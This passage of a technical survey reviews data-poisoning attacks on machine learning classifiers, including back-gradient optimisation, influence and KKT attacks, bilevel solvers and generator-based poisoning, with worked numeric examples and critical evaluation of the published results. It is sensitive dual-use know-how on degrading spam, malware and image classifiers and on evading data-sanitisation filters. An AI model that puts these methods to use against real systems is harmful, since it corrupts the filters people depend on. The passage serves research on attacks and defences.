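A fixed step size can distort the attack much more. When the victim trains to the end, the best position for the poisoning point in the example is $x_c = 10.48$, which brings $w$ to −0.05. With a step size of 0.1, training becomes unstable once $x_c$ exceeds about 3.9, and at 10.48, three steps take $w$ to −55. The validation loss is enormous, but only because the updates overshoot, which the victim could prevent by choosing a smaller step size. Maclaurin and colleagues had a related problem with a small neural network. At high learning rates, the loss after 50 steps changed so erratically that its gradient was of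 little use for finding a better setting. They started with small learning rates and stopped the search when the gradient began to grow.

Research on hyperparameter tuning also provides evidence that short runs favour the wrong choices. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) chose learning rates by looking 100 steps ahead and ended up with values too small by several orders of magnitude. They didn't study poisoning, but the same bias could favour poisoning points that slow the first 100 steps of training and do little lasting harm.

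An attacker with more time can avoid this bias by training to the end and shortening only the backward pass. The last step contributes 0.080 of the 0.113 in the table above, and the last two contribute 0.107, because each earlier step contributes less than the one after it. Shaban and colleagues proved that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept if the training loss is *strongly convex* near the final parameters, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. In their tests on hyperparameter tuning and related tasks, a few backward steps often worked about as well as the full backward pass, with far less memory and half the computation time.

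They also showed how this relates to the implicit gradient. Near the end of training, every backward step adds one term of a series for the inverse Hessian. In the example the series is

$$\tfrac{1}{6} = 0.1\,(1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots),$$

and the first three terms give 0.156 instead of 0.167. The conjugate gradient method usually gets to the inverse faster. If the steepest direction curves 100 times as strongly as the flattest, the error bound after 20 steps is about 82% of its initial value for the series and 12% for conjugate gradients. That advantage depends on having the finished model, which is exactly what the attacker of a neural network lacks.

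Neural networks also lack the strong convexity that the proof assumes, so their early training steps may matter more. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) warns that keeping only a few backward steps causes significant bias in large problems.

### Retracing the run instead of storing it

The backward pass needs the parameters from every step of the forward pass, in reverse order. The simplest approach is to save them all. One network in the 2017 experiments had 54 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, which makes about 570 parameters. Saving these for 200 steps as 32-bit numbers takes less than half a megabyte.

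The total becomes unmanageable for larger networks. ResNet-18, an image classifier that Lu and colleagues attacked in 2022, has about 11 million parameters, or 44 megabytes per copy. Training it with 100 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 256 takes about 20,000 steps, so the full record, with one copy per step, would fill about 880 gigabytes.

Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore proposed recomputing the parameters during the backward pass by running gradient descent in reverse. They credit the idea to Domke and to Maclaurin and colleagues. But Domke's algorithm uses the saved states, and if memory runs short he suggests *checkpointing*, which means saving the parameters only occasionally and repeating the training in between.

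The reverse step in the 2017 paper is

$$w_{t-1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w F(x_c, w_t).$$

The reverse step only approximately undoes the forward step. Training moved from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$ using the gradient at $w_{t-1}$, but the reverse step uses the gradient at $w_t$ because $w_{t-1}$ is still unknown. In the example, reversing from 0.624 gives 0.598, 0.557 and 0.492, while the true values were 0.56, 0.4 and 0.

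The algorithm as printed also computes $M$ and $H$ at the later parameters, so its outer gradient for the example is 0.130 instead of 0.113. This matches the gradient for full training only by coincidence. The validation slope at 0.624 is steeper than it would be for a fully trained model, but the estimated derivative of $w$ is too small, and the two errors cancel. A smaller step size makes the reverse step more accurate. With a step size of 0.01, the first step back from 0.624 misses by 0.0002, compared with 0.038 with the earlier step size.

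One could solve for the earlier parameter exactly, here by subtracting 0.4 from 0.624 and dividing by 0.4, which gives 0.56. But each division multiplies any rounding error by 2.5, so after 40 steps the error has grown by a factor of about $10^{16}$, enough to overwhelm the precision of a standard 64-bit number. Maclaurin and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because training that works well leads from many starting points to the same place, so the final parameters no longer contain enough information to recover the start.

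Their solution uses *momentum*, a common variant of gradient descent in which the parameters have a velocity $v$ that changes gradually:

$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\,g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\, v_{t+1}.$$

The number $\gamma$, below 1, is the fraction of the old velocity kept at each step, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The final velocity makes it possible to retrace the steps in the right order. In the example, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. From $w = 0$ at rest, the first step gives $v = 2$ and $w = 0.4$, and the second gives $v = 1.8$ and $w = 0.76$. Subtracting $0.2 \times 1.8$ from 0.76 undoes the second step and recovers $w = 0.4$ exactly. The slope at 0.4 is −1.6, so the earlier velocity was $(1.8 - 0.5\times 1.6)/0.5 = 2$.

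Rounding still prevents this on a real computer, because multiplying the velocity by $\gamma$ discards its last digits and dividing by $\gamma$ can't restore them. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore represented the velocity as a whole number and saved the remainder that each multiplication would otherwise discard. If $\gamma$ is one half, 12 and 13 both become 6, and a single saved bit records which it was. For $\gamma = 0.9$, their scheme saves about 0.15 bits per parameter and step on average, instead of a new 32-bit number. That cuts the memory by a factor of about 200, so the 880 gigabytes for ResNet-18 would shrink to about 4.4. For $\gamma = 0.98$, the factor is about 1,000.

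Checkpointing would also work for a network of this size. Saving the parameters every 141 steps and recomputing the steps in between, one stretch at a time, takes about 12 gigabytes of memory and roughly twice the computation. Later work on gradients through complete training runs relies on checkpointing, although Maclaurin and colleagues thought in 2015 that it would need too much memory for large networks.

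Muñoz-González and colleagues could have stored every training step for the models they attacked successfully, which would have avoided the error from reversing the steps. The largest of these models was a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters, and saving its 60 training steps takes 1.9 megabytes. The neural network had only 570 parameters.

### Spam, ransomware and digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked a spam filter and a malware detector. The spam data contain 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The malware data contain 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, and 549 harmless programs, each described by 400 yes-or-no features such as changes to the file system. For both tasks they compared three classifiers:

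- logistic regression, with $T = 100$;
- Adaline, a linear classifier that minimises squared error, with $T = 80$;
- a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, with $T = 200$.

Each model had only 100 training examples. The attacker knew all of them, had 400 more for validation, and added at most 20 poisoning points. Each poisoning point began as a copy of a training example with its label flipped. Muñoz-González and colleagues averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

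When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, test error on spam rose to as much as 30% for both linear models and as much as 25% for the network. For comparison, a filter that let every email through would be wrong on 39% of this collection. On ransomware, the linear models did about as badly as on spam, and the network seemed just as vulnerable.

They also tested how much damage the poison does when the attacker computes it against a surrogate model. Points computed against either linear model did almost as much damage to the other, and less but still noticeable damage to the network. Points computed against the network did much less damage to the linear models. On these two tasks, an attacker unsure of the victim's model would therefore have done better to compute the poison against a linear classifier, which also takes less work.

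The next target was a logistic regression that distinguishes all ten MNIST digits. Each of the ten random splits again had separate sets of images, with 1,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing. With $T = 60$ and up to 60 poisoning points (6%), the attack almost doubled the test error, while random label flips raised it far less. The error rose for every digit and was easiest to increase for 5.

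A variant of the attack aimed only to make the model misclassify 8s as 3s. With 40 poisoning points, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the error rate on 3s rose only slightly. Causing this large error on one digit took fewer points than doubling the overall error.

### The convolutional network

These experiments used small models and little data. Muñoz-González and colleagues then made one attempt to poison a *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The network had more than 450,000 parameters, and the attack accounted for all of them. Earlier that year, Koh and Liang had poisoned only a logistic classifier that used the features from a network's second-to-last layer, with the rest of the network frozen.

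Muñoz-González and colleagues describe their attack as the first on a deep network as a whole, but Yang, Wu and colleagues had attacked neural networks five months earlier in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017). They assumed that the victim updates an already trained network on the poison, and they computed the effect of a single update. They did this by changing each pixel slightly in turn and measuring the change in the loss, rather than by differentiating through the update. This was so slow that they looked for a faster method in the same paper. Like the attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues, theirs changed the weights in every layer, but it did not follow a training run from the start.

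The 2017 test on the convolutional network used only the digits 1, 5 and 6. The attacker added 10 poisoning points (1%) to 1,000 training images and optimised the points in two passes. Muñoz-González and colleagues repeated the test on five random splits. The optimised points increased the error slightly, but not significantly, and random label flips had no substantial effect. In the same setting, the optimised points raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random flips raised it only to 2.1%.

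Flipped labels alone were thus nearly harmless to both models at this fraction. The gradient steps made the poison harmful to logistic regression but not to the network. They seem to have changed the network's poisoned images very little, since these were indistinguishable by eye from the originals, while those made for logistic regression were visibly altered. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that the shape of the network's decision function may be responsible, since changes too small to see can also make a trained network misclassify an image.

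The gradient may instead have been inaccurate because of the short training run or the approximate reversal, or the search may have stopped at a small peak near its starting point, as it did in one of the previous section's examples. Or perhaps no ten images would have done much harm, because a network with 450,000 parameters can memorise ten wrong labels without changing its predictions on other images. The experiment isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

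Poison didn't transfer between the two models either. The points that more than doubled logistic regression's error had no effect on the convolutional network. The points crafted against the network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips, as one would expect, since the images had barely changed.

Muñoz-González and colleagues claim more than these results show. They conclude that the method can be applied efficiently to "large neural networks and deep learning architectures" and that a small fraction of poison can significantly compromise neural networks. But the network that was significantly compromised had only ten hidden neurons and 100 training examples. The experiment on the larger network shows that the algorithm can run on a deep network, which was impractical with the exact attacks, but not that it can find damaging poison for one. The researchers acknowledge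 that deep networks seemed more resilient in this simple case, and they name the lack of an extensive evaluation as their main limitation.

*MetaPoison* (2020) reports that the back-gradient attack compromises simple models but does not work for deep networks. *Witches' Brew* (2020) calls direct optimisation intractable for deep networks because it requires differentiating through the entire training procedure. That is a good reason not to differentiate through a full training run, but it doesn't explain the 2017 failure, because that attack used a truncated run and the computation finished. Lu and colleagues later ran the attack on the full MNIST training data and found it very slow and much less effective there.

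## 2017 to 2022: linear approximations of how a model responds to poison

Back-gradient optimisation shortens each training run, but the attacker still has to repeat the run every time they change the poison. With a linear approximation, the attacker instead trains the model once and then estimates how each possible poisoning point would change it. The usual estimate is the *influence function*, which Koh and Liang applied to poisoning in 2017.

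### The influence function

Let $F(w)$ be the training loss summed over the clean examples, $w^*$ the parameters that minimize it, and $\ell(z, w)$ the loss on a new example $z$. Suppose the new example enters the training set with a weight $s$, where $s = 0$ leaves it out and $s = 1$ counts it like any other example. Training then ends where

$$\nabla_w F(w) + s\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w) = 0.$$

As with the implicit gradient, differentiating this condition shows how the parameters respond. At $s = 0$ they shift at the following rate, where $H$ is the Hessian of the clean training loss:

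$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w^*).$$

The approximation assumes that the parameters keep moving at this rate until $s = 1$, so that adding the example changes them by

$$\Delta w \approx -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w^*).$$

Differentiating this estimate with respect to the features of the new example gives $-H^{-1}M$, the same expression as in the implicit gradient. The two differ only in which model the attacker uses to evaluate it. The implicit gradient uses the model trained on the current poison, so it is exact but requires retraining every time the poison changes. The influence estimate can use the clean model throughout, so the attacker needs to train only once. In the scalar example with $x_c = 1$, the derivative is −0.389 at the poisoned model and −3/5 = −0.6 at the clean model.

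### When the estimate breaks down

The clean data in that example give $w = 1$ and $H = 5$. At $w = 1$, the loss on the poisoning point (1, −1) has a slope of 2, so the influence function predicts that $w$ will change by −2/5 for each copy of the point the attacker adds.

| Copies of the point | Predicted change in $w$ | True change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.57 |
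| 10 | −4.0 | −1.33 |
| 100 | −40 | −1.90 |

The true change for $k$ copies is $-2k/(5+k)$. It never goes past −2, because at $w = -1$ the model fits the poison perfectly and the poison's gradient is zero. The linear prediction, $-2k/5$, leaves out the $k$ in the denominator, which is the curvature that the poison adds to the training loss.

Ten poisoning points against two clean ones is an unrealistic ratio. A more realistic case has 1,000 clean examples, half at (1, 1) and half at (2, 2), with 30 poisoning points (3%). The clean curvature is now 2,500. If all 30 poisoning points are at (1, −1), they add only 30 to the curvature, and the change predicted by the influence function is about 1% too large. If they are at (10, −1), they add 3,000, and the predicted change is −1.32, more than twice the true change of −0.60.

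The estimate is therefore good only when the poison is mild. An indiscriminate attack has to change the model a lot, which takes many poison points or extreme ones, and in both cases the poison contributes much of the curvature. The example also understates the error, since the Hessian of a squared error doesn't depend on the parameters. With most other losses, the Hessian changes as the parameters do, which adds more error.

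An attacker can limit the error by retraining regularly and using the formula only for the next small step. But this brings back the training runs that the approximation was supposed to avoid.

### The influence attack

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the formula in this more careful way in one of its three attacks on linear SVMs. The victim discards the most suspicious 5% of each class before training, and the paper tests five filters for choosing which examples to discard. Two measure an example's distance from its class average, either in all directions or only along the line between the two class averages. The other three discard, respectively, examples with a high loss, examples far from the data's main directions of variation, and examples far from their nearest neighbours. The paper scores each attack by the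 lowest test error it causes under any of the five filters. None of the existing attacks the paper tested could evade these filters.

They first reduce the computation with a theorem about two-class SVMs and logistic regression. If any set of poisoning points leads to certain trained parameters, then copies of just two distinct points, one per class, can lead to the same parameters without increasing the total number of poisoning points. The reason is easiest to see for an SVM, where a poisoning point inside the margin affects the parameters in proportion to its feature values, so ten such points with the same label have the same effect as ten copies of their average. The average must also be a permitted point, which holds if the filter's permitted region is convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its points.

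This reduces the number of points to optimise in the cost formula from the first section, without weakening the attack. Three per cent of the Enron spam data is 124 emails, but the attacker only has to optimise two. Identical points also look normal to a filter that checks for near neighbours. A victim could delete duplicates, but Koh and colleagues note that a little random noise would disguise them.

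Otherwise, the attack follows the usual loop of retraining the model, computing the implicit gradient with conjugate gradients, and moving the poison. Each round requires solving only one linear system for both points. If a point leaves the region that the two distance filters allow, the attacker replaces it with the nearest allowed point.

The SVM's loss is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives poor directions. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with a smooth curve close to the original.

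| Dataset | Clean training examples | Features | Clean error | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% | 21% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | too slow to run |

On Enron, 1% poison raised the error to 13%. A basic version of the attack, similar to earlier gradient attacks, never raised it above 10%. This version optimised every point separately, used the original loss, and rounded word counts to whole numbers in a way that pushed some emails outside the permitted region.

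The attacker in these experiments optimises the poison against the test set, so the errors are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new emails. The attack also needed too much computation to run on the film reviews, because each round still involves training the model, solving a linear system and searching for the nearest permitted point.

### One loss for both sides

Steinhardt and colleagues had found a way in 2017 to do without the outer gradient. The bilevel problem is awkward because the attacker and the victim care about different losses. As Koh and colleagues describe the method, it replaces both with a single loss, which the attacker tries to raise and the victim tries to lower. If the test data come from the same source as the clean training data, the training set is large and the model doesn't overfit, then the test loss is close to the clean training loss. Losses are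 never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only increase the total:

$$L(D_{val}, w) \approx L(D_{tr}, w) \le L(D_{tr}, w) + \varepsilon\, L(D_p, w).$$

Here $L$ is an average over each dataset and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning fraction. The victim minimizes the right-hand side in training (up to a constant factor), and the attacker now maximizes it.

This makes the calculation much easier because the victim's parameters already minimise the shared loss, so a small shift in them hardly changes it. The attacker can therefore ignore the shift and no longer needs the Hessian. When the loss is convex, the attacker can also swap the order of the two optimisations and run them together. At each step, the program finds the permitted point on which the current model has the highest loss, then updates the model as if that point made up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. The attacker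 uses the points found along the way as the poison.

In the scalar example, where the poisoning point's label is −1, an attacker who climbs the shared loss from $x_c = 1$ ends at $x_c = 5$. Retraining then gives $w = 0$ and a validation loss of 0.5, not far below the maximum of 0.549 at $x_c = 10.48$. The attacker also reaches $x_c = 5$ when starting from −0.3, whereas following the exact outer gradient from there led to a useless peak at −0.48.

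The attack misses the best position because the shared loss includes the loss on the poison. At $x_c = 5$ the shared loss is 3.0, of which 0.5 comes from the poison. At $x_c = 10.48$ the model does worse on the clean data but fits the poison better, and the shared loss is only 2.87. The method thus favours points that the model cannot fit, even when other points would do more harm. These points have a high loss, so a loss filter is also more likely to catch them. Koh and colleagues improved the method by using the target parameters described below.

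The inequality also gives the victim a guarantee. Whatever the attacker inserts, the trained model's loss on the clean training data cannot exceed the highest value the shared loss can reach. In the scalar example this limit is 3.0, and the worst clean loss that any $x_c$ can cause is 2.74. Steinhardt and colleagues used this limit to show that the two distance filters protect the MNIST task at small poisoning fractions and, to a lesser extent, Dogfish.

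This explains why the influence attack failed on MNIST at a poisoning fraction of 3%. No attack could have done much better within those filters, so more computation would not have helped. At 30%, however, a specialised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error on the same task by 39 percentage points, while the influence attack raised it by only 7.5. The specialised attack worked partly by shifting the class averages until one of the filters stopped working. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen poor step sizes or starting points for the influence attack, or that gradient methods may work poorly at such large fractions.

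### Choosing the parameters first

The third attack by Koh and colleagues begins by choosing the harmful parameters that the victim should end up with, which they call *decoy parameters*. The attacker then looks for poison that makes training end there. They named it the KKT attack, after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum in a problem with constraints. In its simplest form, the condition is that the slopes of the clean data and of the poison cancel at the chosen parameters $w_d$:

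$$\nabla_w F(w_d) + \sum_{z \in D_p} \nabla_w \ell(z, w_d) = 0.$$

Since $w_d$ is fixed, the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model or work out how it would respond. For an SVM, once the attacker decides how to split the poison between the two classes, finding the points is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

In the scalar example, the clean data have a slope of −5 at $w = 0$ and the poison has a slope of $x_c$, so setting $x_c = 5$ makes $w = 0$ the trained value. A target of −0.5 is out of reach because the clean slope there is −7.5 and the poison can offset at most 0.5 of it, at $x_c = 1$. Inserting that point gives only $w = 0.667$. A target slightly out of reach can still be useful. Aiming for −0.06 gives $x_c = 8.33$, and retraining then gives $w = -0.045$, which is more harmful than the 0 achieved with the easier target. Koh and colleagues likewise found that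 an ambitious target sometimes did more damage than a modest one that the attack reached exactly.

Good targets should have a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data, or the victim's training will produce a different model. To find them, Koh and colleagues added label-flipped test examples to the clean data and trained a model on the mixture. They preferred test examples on which the clean model had a high loss, because flipping those conflicts least with the rest of the data. By varying how many examples they flipped and how often they repeated each one, they produced 99 candidates for Enron. They discarded the clearly worse ones and ran the attack on the remaining 48.

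The KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach a test error of 17% on Enron, using two processor cores. The influence attack took 286 minutes with the same cores and a graphics card. When neither attack updated its estimate of the filters during the run, the influence attack reached a final error of 18.3%, compared with 22.5% for the KKT attack. The KKT attack was also fast enough to use on the film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 27.8%. The highest errors from any of the three attacks were 24% on Enron and 29% on the reviews.

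Following the exact local gradient took over 600 times as much computation as a rough search over targets, and it produced weaker poison. But the KKT attack requires the victim's training problem to be convex, as it is for a linear SVM. Trying every division of the poison among the classes also becomes impractical when there are many classes, and the method for finding targets ignores the victim's filters. Later work on target parameters examines which targets an attacker can reach.

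The influence and KKT attacks can also target a *subpopulation*, one group of inputs rather than all of them. Koh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every article from one website. The attacker replaces the test set with articles from that site and runs either attack as before. The min-max attack can't be used this way because it assumes that the test data resemble the training data.

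### General solvers for bilevel problems

Other researchers developed methods for bilevel problems in general and used poisoning as one of several tests. The penalty method of Mehra and Hamm removes both the full training run and the inverse Hessian. It treats the poison and the model's parameters as variables of one problem and charges a penalty whenever the training slopes are not zero. For a poisoning attack, the program minimizes

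$$-V(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \nabla_w F(x_c, w)\rVert^2,$$

where $F$ now includes the poison and $V$ is the validation loss. It takes a few steps on $w$, then one on the poison, and gradually raises $\gamma$ so that the parameters come closer and closer to those of a properly trained model.

In the scalar example with $x_c = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the best $w$ is 0.657, slightly below the trained value of 0.667. The remaining training slope is −0.057, close to the product of the inverse Hessian and the validation slope (−0.056), which the attacker would otherwise have to compute. The resulting gradient for the poison is 0.132, compared with the exact value of 0.130. Mehra and Hamm proved that the method's gradient converges to the exact one as $\gamma$ grows, if the inner problem has a single solution and an invertible Hessian.

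They repeated the 2017 attack on logistic regression with 1,000 MNIST training images. They updated all the poisoning images at once, changing up to 47,040 pixel values, and ran 20 training steps for each update. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, which was 87 without poison. The "linear system" column gives results for their version of the approach that approximately solves for the inverse-Hessian product.

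| Poisoning fraction | Random label flips | Back-gradient (2017) | Linear system | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.7 | 85 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| 3% | 85.2 | 82 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| 6% | 84.6 | 79 | 66.9 | 67.6 |

With 6% poison, the newer solvers raised the error from 13% to about 33%, while the back-gradient attack raised it to 21%. Mehra and Hamm copied the 2017 figures from the original paper, so differences in regularisation or training may explain part of the gap. But a gap of about 12 percentage points suggests that the back-gradient attack did much less damage than was possible with this much poison. The attack moved one poison point at a time and used short training runs with an inaccurate reversal, any of which could have weakened it.

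The two newer solvers did about equally well, but the penalty method took about half the time. It needs a suitable starting value for $\gamma$. The victim's accuracy was 67.6% when $\gamma$ started at 10, 73.4% when it started at 1, and 72.0% when it started at 100. Both solvers also worked when aimed at a single group of inputs. With 6% poison, the model read about 70% of the 8s as 3s, compared with 33% after simple label flips.

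Another of Mehra and Hamm's experiments shows how inverse-Hessian gradients can fail on a neural network, though they didn't try the indiscriminate attack on one. They gave a network CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes), with wrong labels on half of the training set, and used bilevel optimisation to learn how much weight each image should get. The penalty method reached an accuracy of 79.0%. The linear-system method reached 68.1%, lower than the 70.3% from training on only the clean validation images. Since the two methods had tied on logistic regression, the network's non-convex loss is a likely cause, though 20 steps may also have been too few to solve the linear system. The linear-system method also failed on small artificial problems whose Hessians had no inverse, even with a correction meant to make the matrix invertible.

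The penalty method can overestimate the damage to a neural network because it optimizes the model's parameters along with the poison. If training could end at several different minima, the method arrives at the one that is best for the attacker, but the victim's training may end at one where the model is less damaged.

Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, tested solvers on a much larger poisoning problem. The victim is a linear classifier trained on 45,000 MNIST images. The attacker alters 9,000 of them, keeping each within a fixed distance of the original, and adds none. The attacker must therefore choose about seven million pixel values, far too many to optimize by moving one point at a time.

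They compared six solvers. Each run could use up to two million per-example gradients or Hessian-vector products. They tried 200 random settings per solver and kept the setting that did the most damage on the validation set.

| Solver | Training steps per update of the poison | Test accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | 418 | 76.8% |
| Amigo | 155 | 78.0% |
| BSGM | 287 | 78.1% |
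| ALSET variant, full training set at each step | 1 | 83.0% |
| ALSET variant | 1 | 90.8% |
| ALSET | 1 | 90.9% |

Grazzi and colleagues proposed BSGM, which trains the model from the same starting point after each update. StochBiO and Amigo continue from the previous model, which usually saves steps. The three methods are too close to rank, since their ten best settings averaged between 79% and 81%.

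The gap between these solvers and those that take a single training step is much larger. The paper gives no accuracy for clean data, but a linear SVM trained on all ten digits reached 92.5% in the experiments of Koh and colleagues. Relative to that figure, the best attack lowered accuracy by about 16 points and the weakest by less than two. The weakest solvers probably failed because they update the poison using a model that has barely adapted to the previous update.

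Two million gradients correspond to about 44 passes over the training set. Grazzi and colleagues trained each final model for 1,000 passes, so a single attack run took less computation than training the victim. Searching over 200 settings raises the total to nearly 9,000 passes, or about nine training runs of the victim. For a linear model, then, an attack on a fifth of a large training set no longer takes much computation, though the attacker also has to count the search for good settings.

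### Whether linear models need bilevel optimisation at all

Cinà and colleagues argued in 2021 that the attacker can skip the bilevel problem when the victim is a linear classifier. Their heuristic, Beta Poisoning, looks for a point in the region where one class is densest and labels it as the other class. It builds each point as a weighted mixture of 15 to 30 real images and adjusts only the weights, so it optimises far fewer numbers than an image has pixels. It never trains the victim's model and needs only a sample of similar data, not the actual training set.

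They tested the heuristic on pairs of MNIST digits with 400 training images. It made 100 poisoning points in about 11 seconds, while the bilevel attacks took two to three minutes against an SVM and four to eight minutes against logistic regression. The heuristic did about as much damage as these attacks, and more when the victim used little regularisation. On the images of horses and ships from the first section, where the bilevel attack on logistic regression took almost five hours, the heuristic took about 7 seconds.

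This is good evidence that those particular bilevel attacks waste computation on linear models, but not that the heuristic finds the most damaging poison. In a two-dimensional illustration by Cinà and colleagues, the position that maximises the validation loss is far from the dense region where the heuristic puts its points. The heuristic matches older solvers, and the results of Mehra and Hamm suggest that a better solver can find far more damaging poison. Optimisation isn't always slow, either. The KKT attack took 27 seconds on a training set ten times as large.

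The comparison of times also uses 25% poison, enough that even crudely placed points can do harm, while Koh and colleagues allowed at most 3%. Cinà and colleagues assumed a victim who doesn't filter the data. A filter that measures distance from the class average may easily spot a point from the middle of one class with the label of the other, so the heuristic could lose much of its effect against the victims that Koh and colleagues considered, who do filter.

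The two groups also disagree about regularisation, the penalty on large parameters. Cinà and colleagues found that strongly regularised classifiers resisted poison better, while Koh and colleagues warn that more regularisation can make a model easier to poison. A flexible model can fit a few poisoned points without changing much elsewhere, whereas a constrained one has to trade off its fit to the poison against its fit to the clean data. Which effect is stronger may depend on the dataset and on whether the attacker accounts for the regularisation.

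Cinà and colleagues left non-linear classifiers to future work. Their heuristic amounts to carefully choosing mislabelled examples, and mislabelled digits had no substantial effect on a convolutional network in the 2017 test. If the same holds for other networks, an attacker who wants to damage one must still optimise the poison, without the convexity that made the fast methods in this section work.

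## 2017 to 2019: training a generator to produce the poison

Optimising poison against a neural network takes a lot of computation, partly because the attacker repeats the work for every new point. From 2017, several groups instead trained a generator to output the points. Training the generator also takes a lot of computation, but each new point should then need only one *forward pass*, a single evaluation of the generator, which usually takes milliseconds.

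### Optimising the generator instead of the points

Let $G_\xi$ be a generator with parameters $\xi$. Its input $z$ may be a list of random numbers or a real image, and its output is a poisoning point $x = G_\xi(z)$. The attacker now searches for the best $\xi$ instead of the best points:

$$\max_{\xi}\; L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; L\big(D_{tr}\cup \{G_\xi(z_1),\dots,G_\xi(z_n)\},\, w\big).$$

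The inner problem is the same as before. By the chain rule, the gradient for the generator is

$$\frac{dV}{d\xi} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{dG_\xi(z_i)}{d\xi}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{dV}{dx_i}.$$

Computing the first factor takes one ordinary backward pass through the generator. The second factor is the outer gradient described in the earlier sections, which the attacker must still compute or find a substitute for.

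The cost formula from the first section becomes

$$\text{cost} = \text{generator updates}\times(\text{one training run}+\text{one outer gradient}) + \text{points}\times\text{one forward pass}.$$

With a generator, the number of training runs no longer grows in proportion to the number of poison points. In the first section's invented example, each of 300 points took 40 updates of five minutes, or 200 minutes, so the whole attack took 1,000 hours. Suppose that training a generator takes 2,000 five-minute updates, or 10,000 minutes, which is about a week. The two methods then take equally long for 10,000/200 = 50 points, and for 300 points the generator takes a sixth of the time. With ten times as many images and poison points, and training runs ten times as long, the direct attack would take more than eleven years. The generator would take about ten weeks, if 2,000 updates were still enough.

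This comparison overstates the generator's advantage because the direct attacker in the example moves one point at a time. Mehra and Hamm moved all their points together, and a direct attack that does this doesn't need more training runs for each added point, as with the generator. If 40 joint updates were enough, the direct attack on the smaller dataset would take 200 minutes, far less than training the generator. The generator would still have the advantage that the attacker could use it to make more points later, for example when the victim collects more data.

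### The autoencoder of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues compared a generator with their slow direct method, which starts from a real image with a wrong label. The direct method tests a small change to each pixel in turn, then moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the updated network's loss on a group of clean images. Each step takes 784 trial changes for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

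Their generator is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and reconstructs an image from them. For MNIST it has two hidden layers of 200 neurons. After training the autoencoder in advance, the attacker repeats this loop:

1. Update the victim's network on the current poisoned image.
2. Measure the updated network's loss on a group of clean images, and compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels of the clean images.
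3. Weight the gradient by a reward that depends on whether the loss has risen since the previous round, and use the result to update the autoencoder.
4. Pass the poisoned image through the autoencoder to get the next version, and stop when the loss no longer rises much.

The gradient in the second step is a questionable substitute for the outer gradient. It measures how the loss would change if the clean images changed and the network stayed fixed, but the attacker needs to know how changing the poison would change the network. Yang and colleagues write that their method calculates the missing second derivative "implicitly", but they give no derivation. The reward is the only signal that reflects whether the poison has become more harmful.

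The table gives the average time to make one poisoned image and the lowest accuracy the victim's network reached. Before the attack, its accuracy was 96.8% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Clean images in the group | Seconds, direct | Seconds, generator | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 346 | 3.9 | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| MNIST | 100 | 36 | 3.4 | 9.6% | 17.0% |
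| MNIST | 10 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 9.7% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 3,448 | 14.4 | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 581 | 11.7 | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 260 | 12.6 | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The generator's largest speed-up over the direct method is 239-fold, on CIFAR-10 with groups of 1,000 images. But the direct method does almost as much damage with groups of 10, so an attacker who wanted speed would use the smaller groups. With groups of 10 on MNIST, the direct method brings accuracy down to 9.7% in 4.2 seconds, while the generator takes at least 3.4 seconds and leaves accuracy at 16% or more. On CIFAR-10, the generator is still about 20 times faster for similar damage.

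Most of this gain comes from avoiding the trial change to every pixel, which back-gradient optimisation also does. Yang and colleagues' algorithm outputs only one poisoned image per run, so their times include many updates of the autoencoder and do not measure how fast a forward pass through a finished generator would be.

These times exclude the autoencoder's initial training, for which the paper gives no figure. If that training took ten minutes (an invented number), the generator would make up for that time after one to three images on CIFAR-10, depending on the group size. On MNIST, it would take two images with groups of 1,000 and about 1,800 with groups of 10. The 1,800 figure is calculated from a time difference of a third of a second, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

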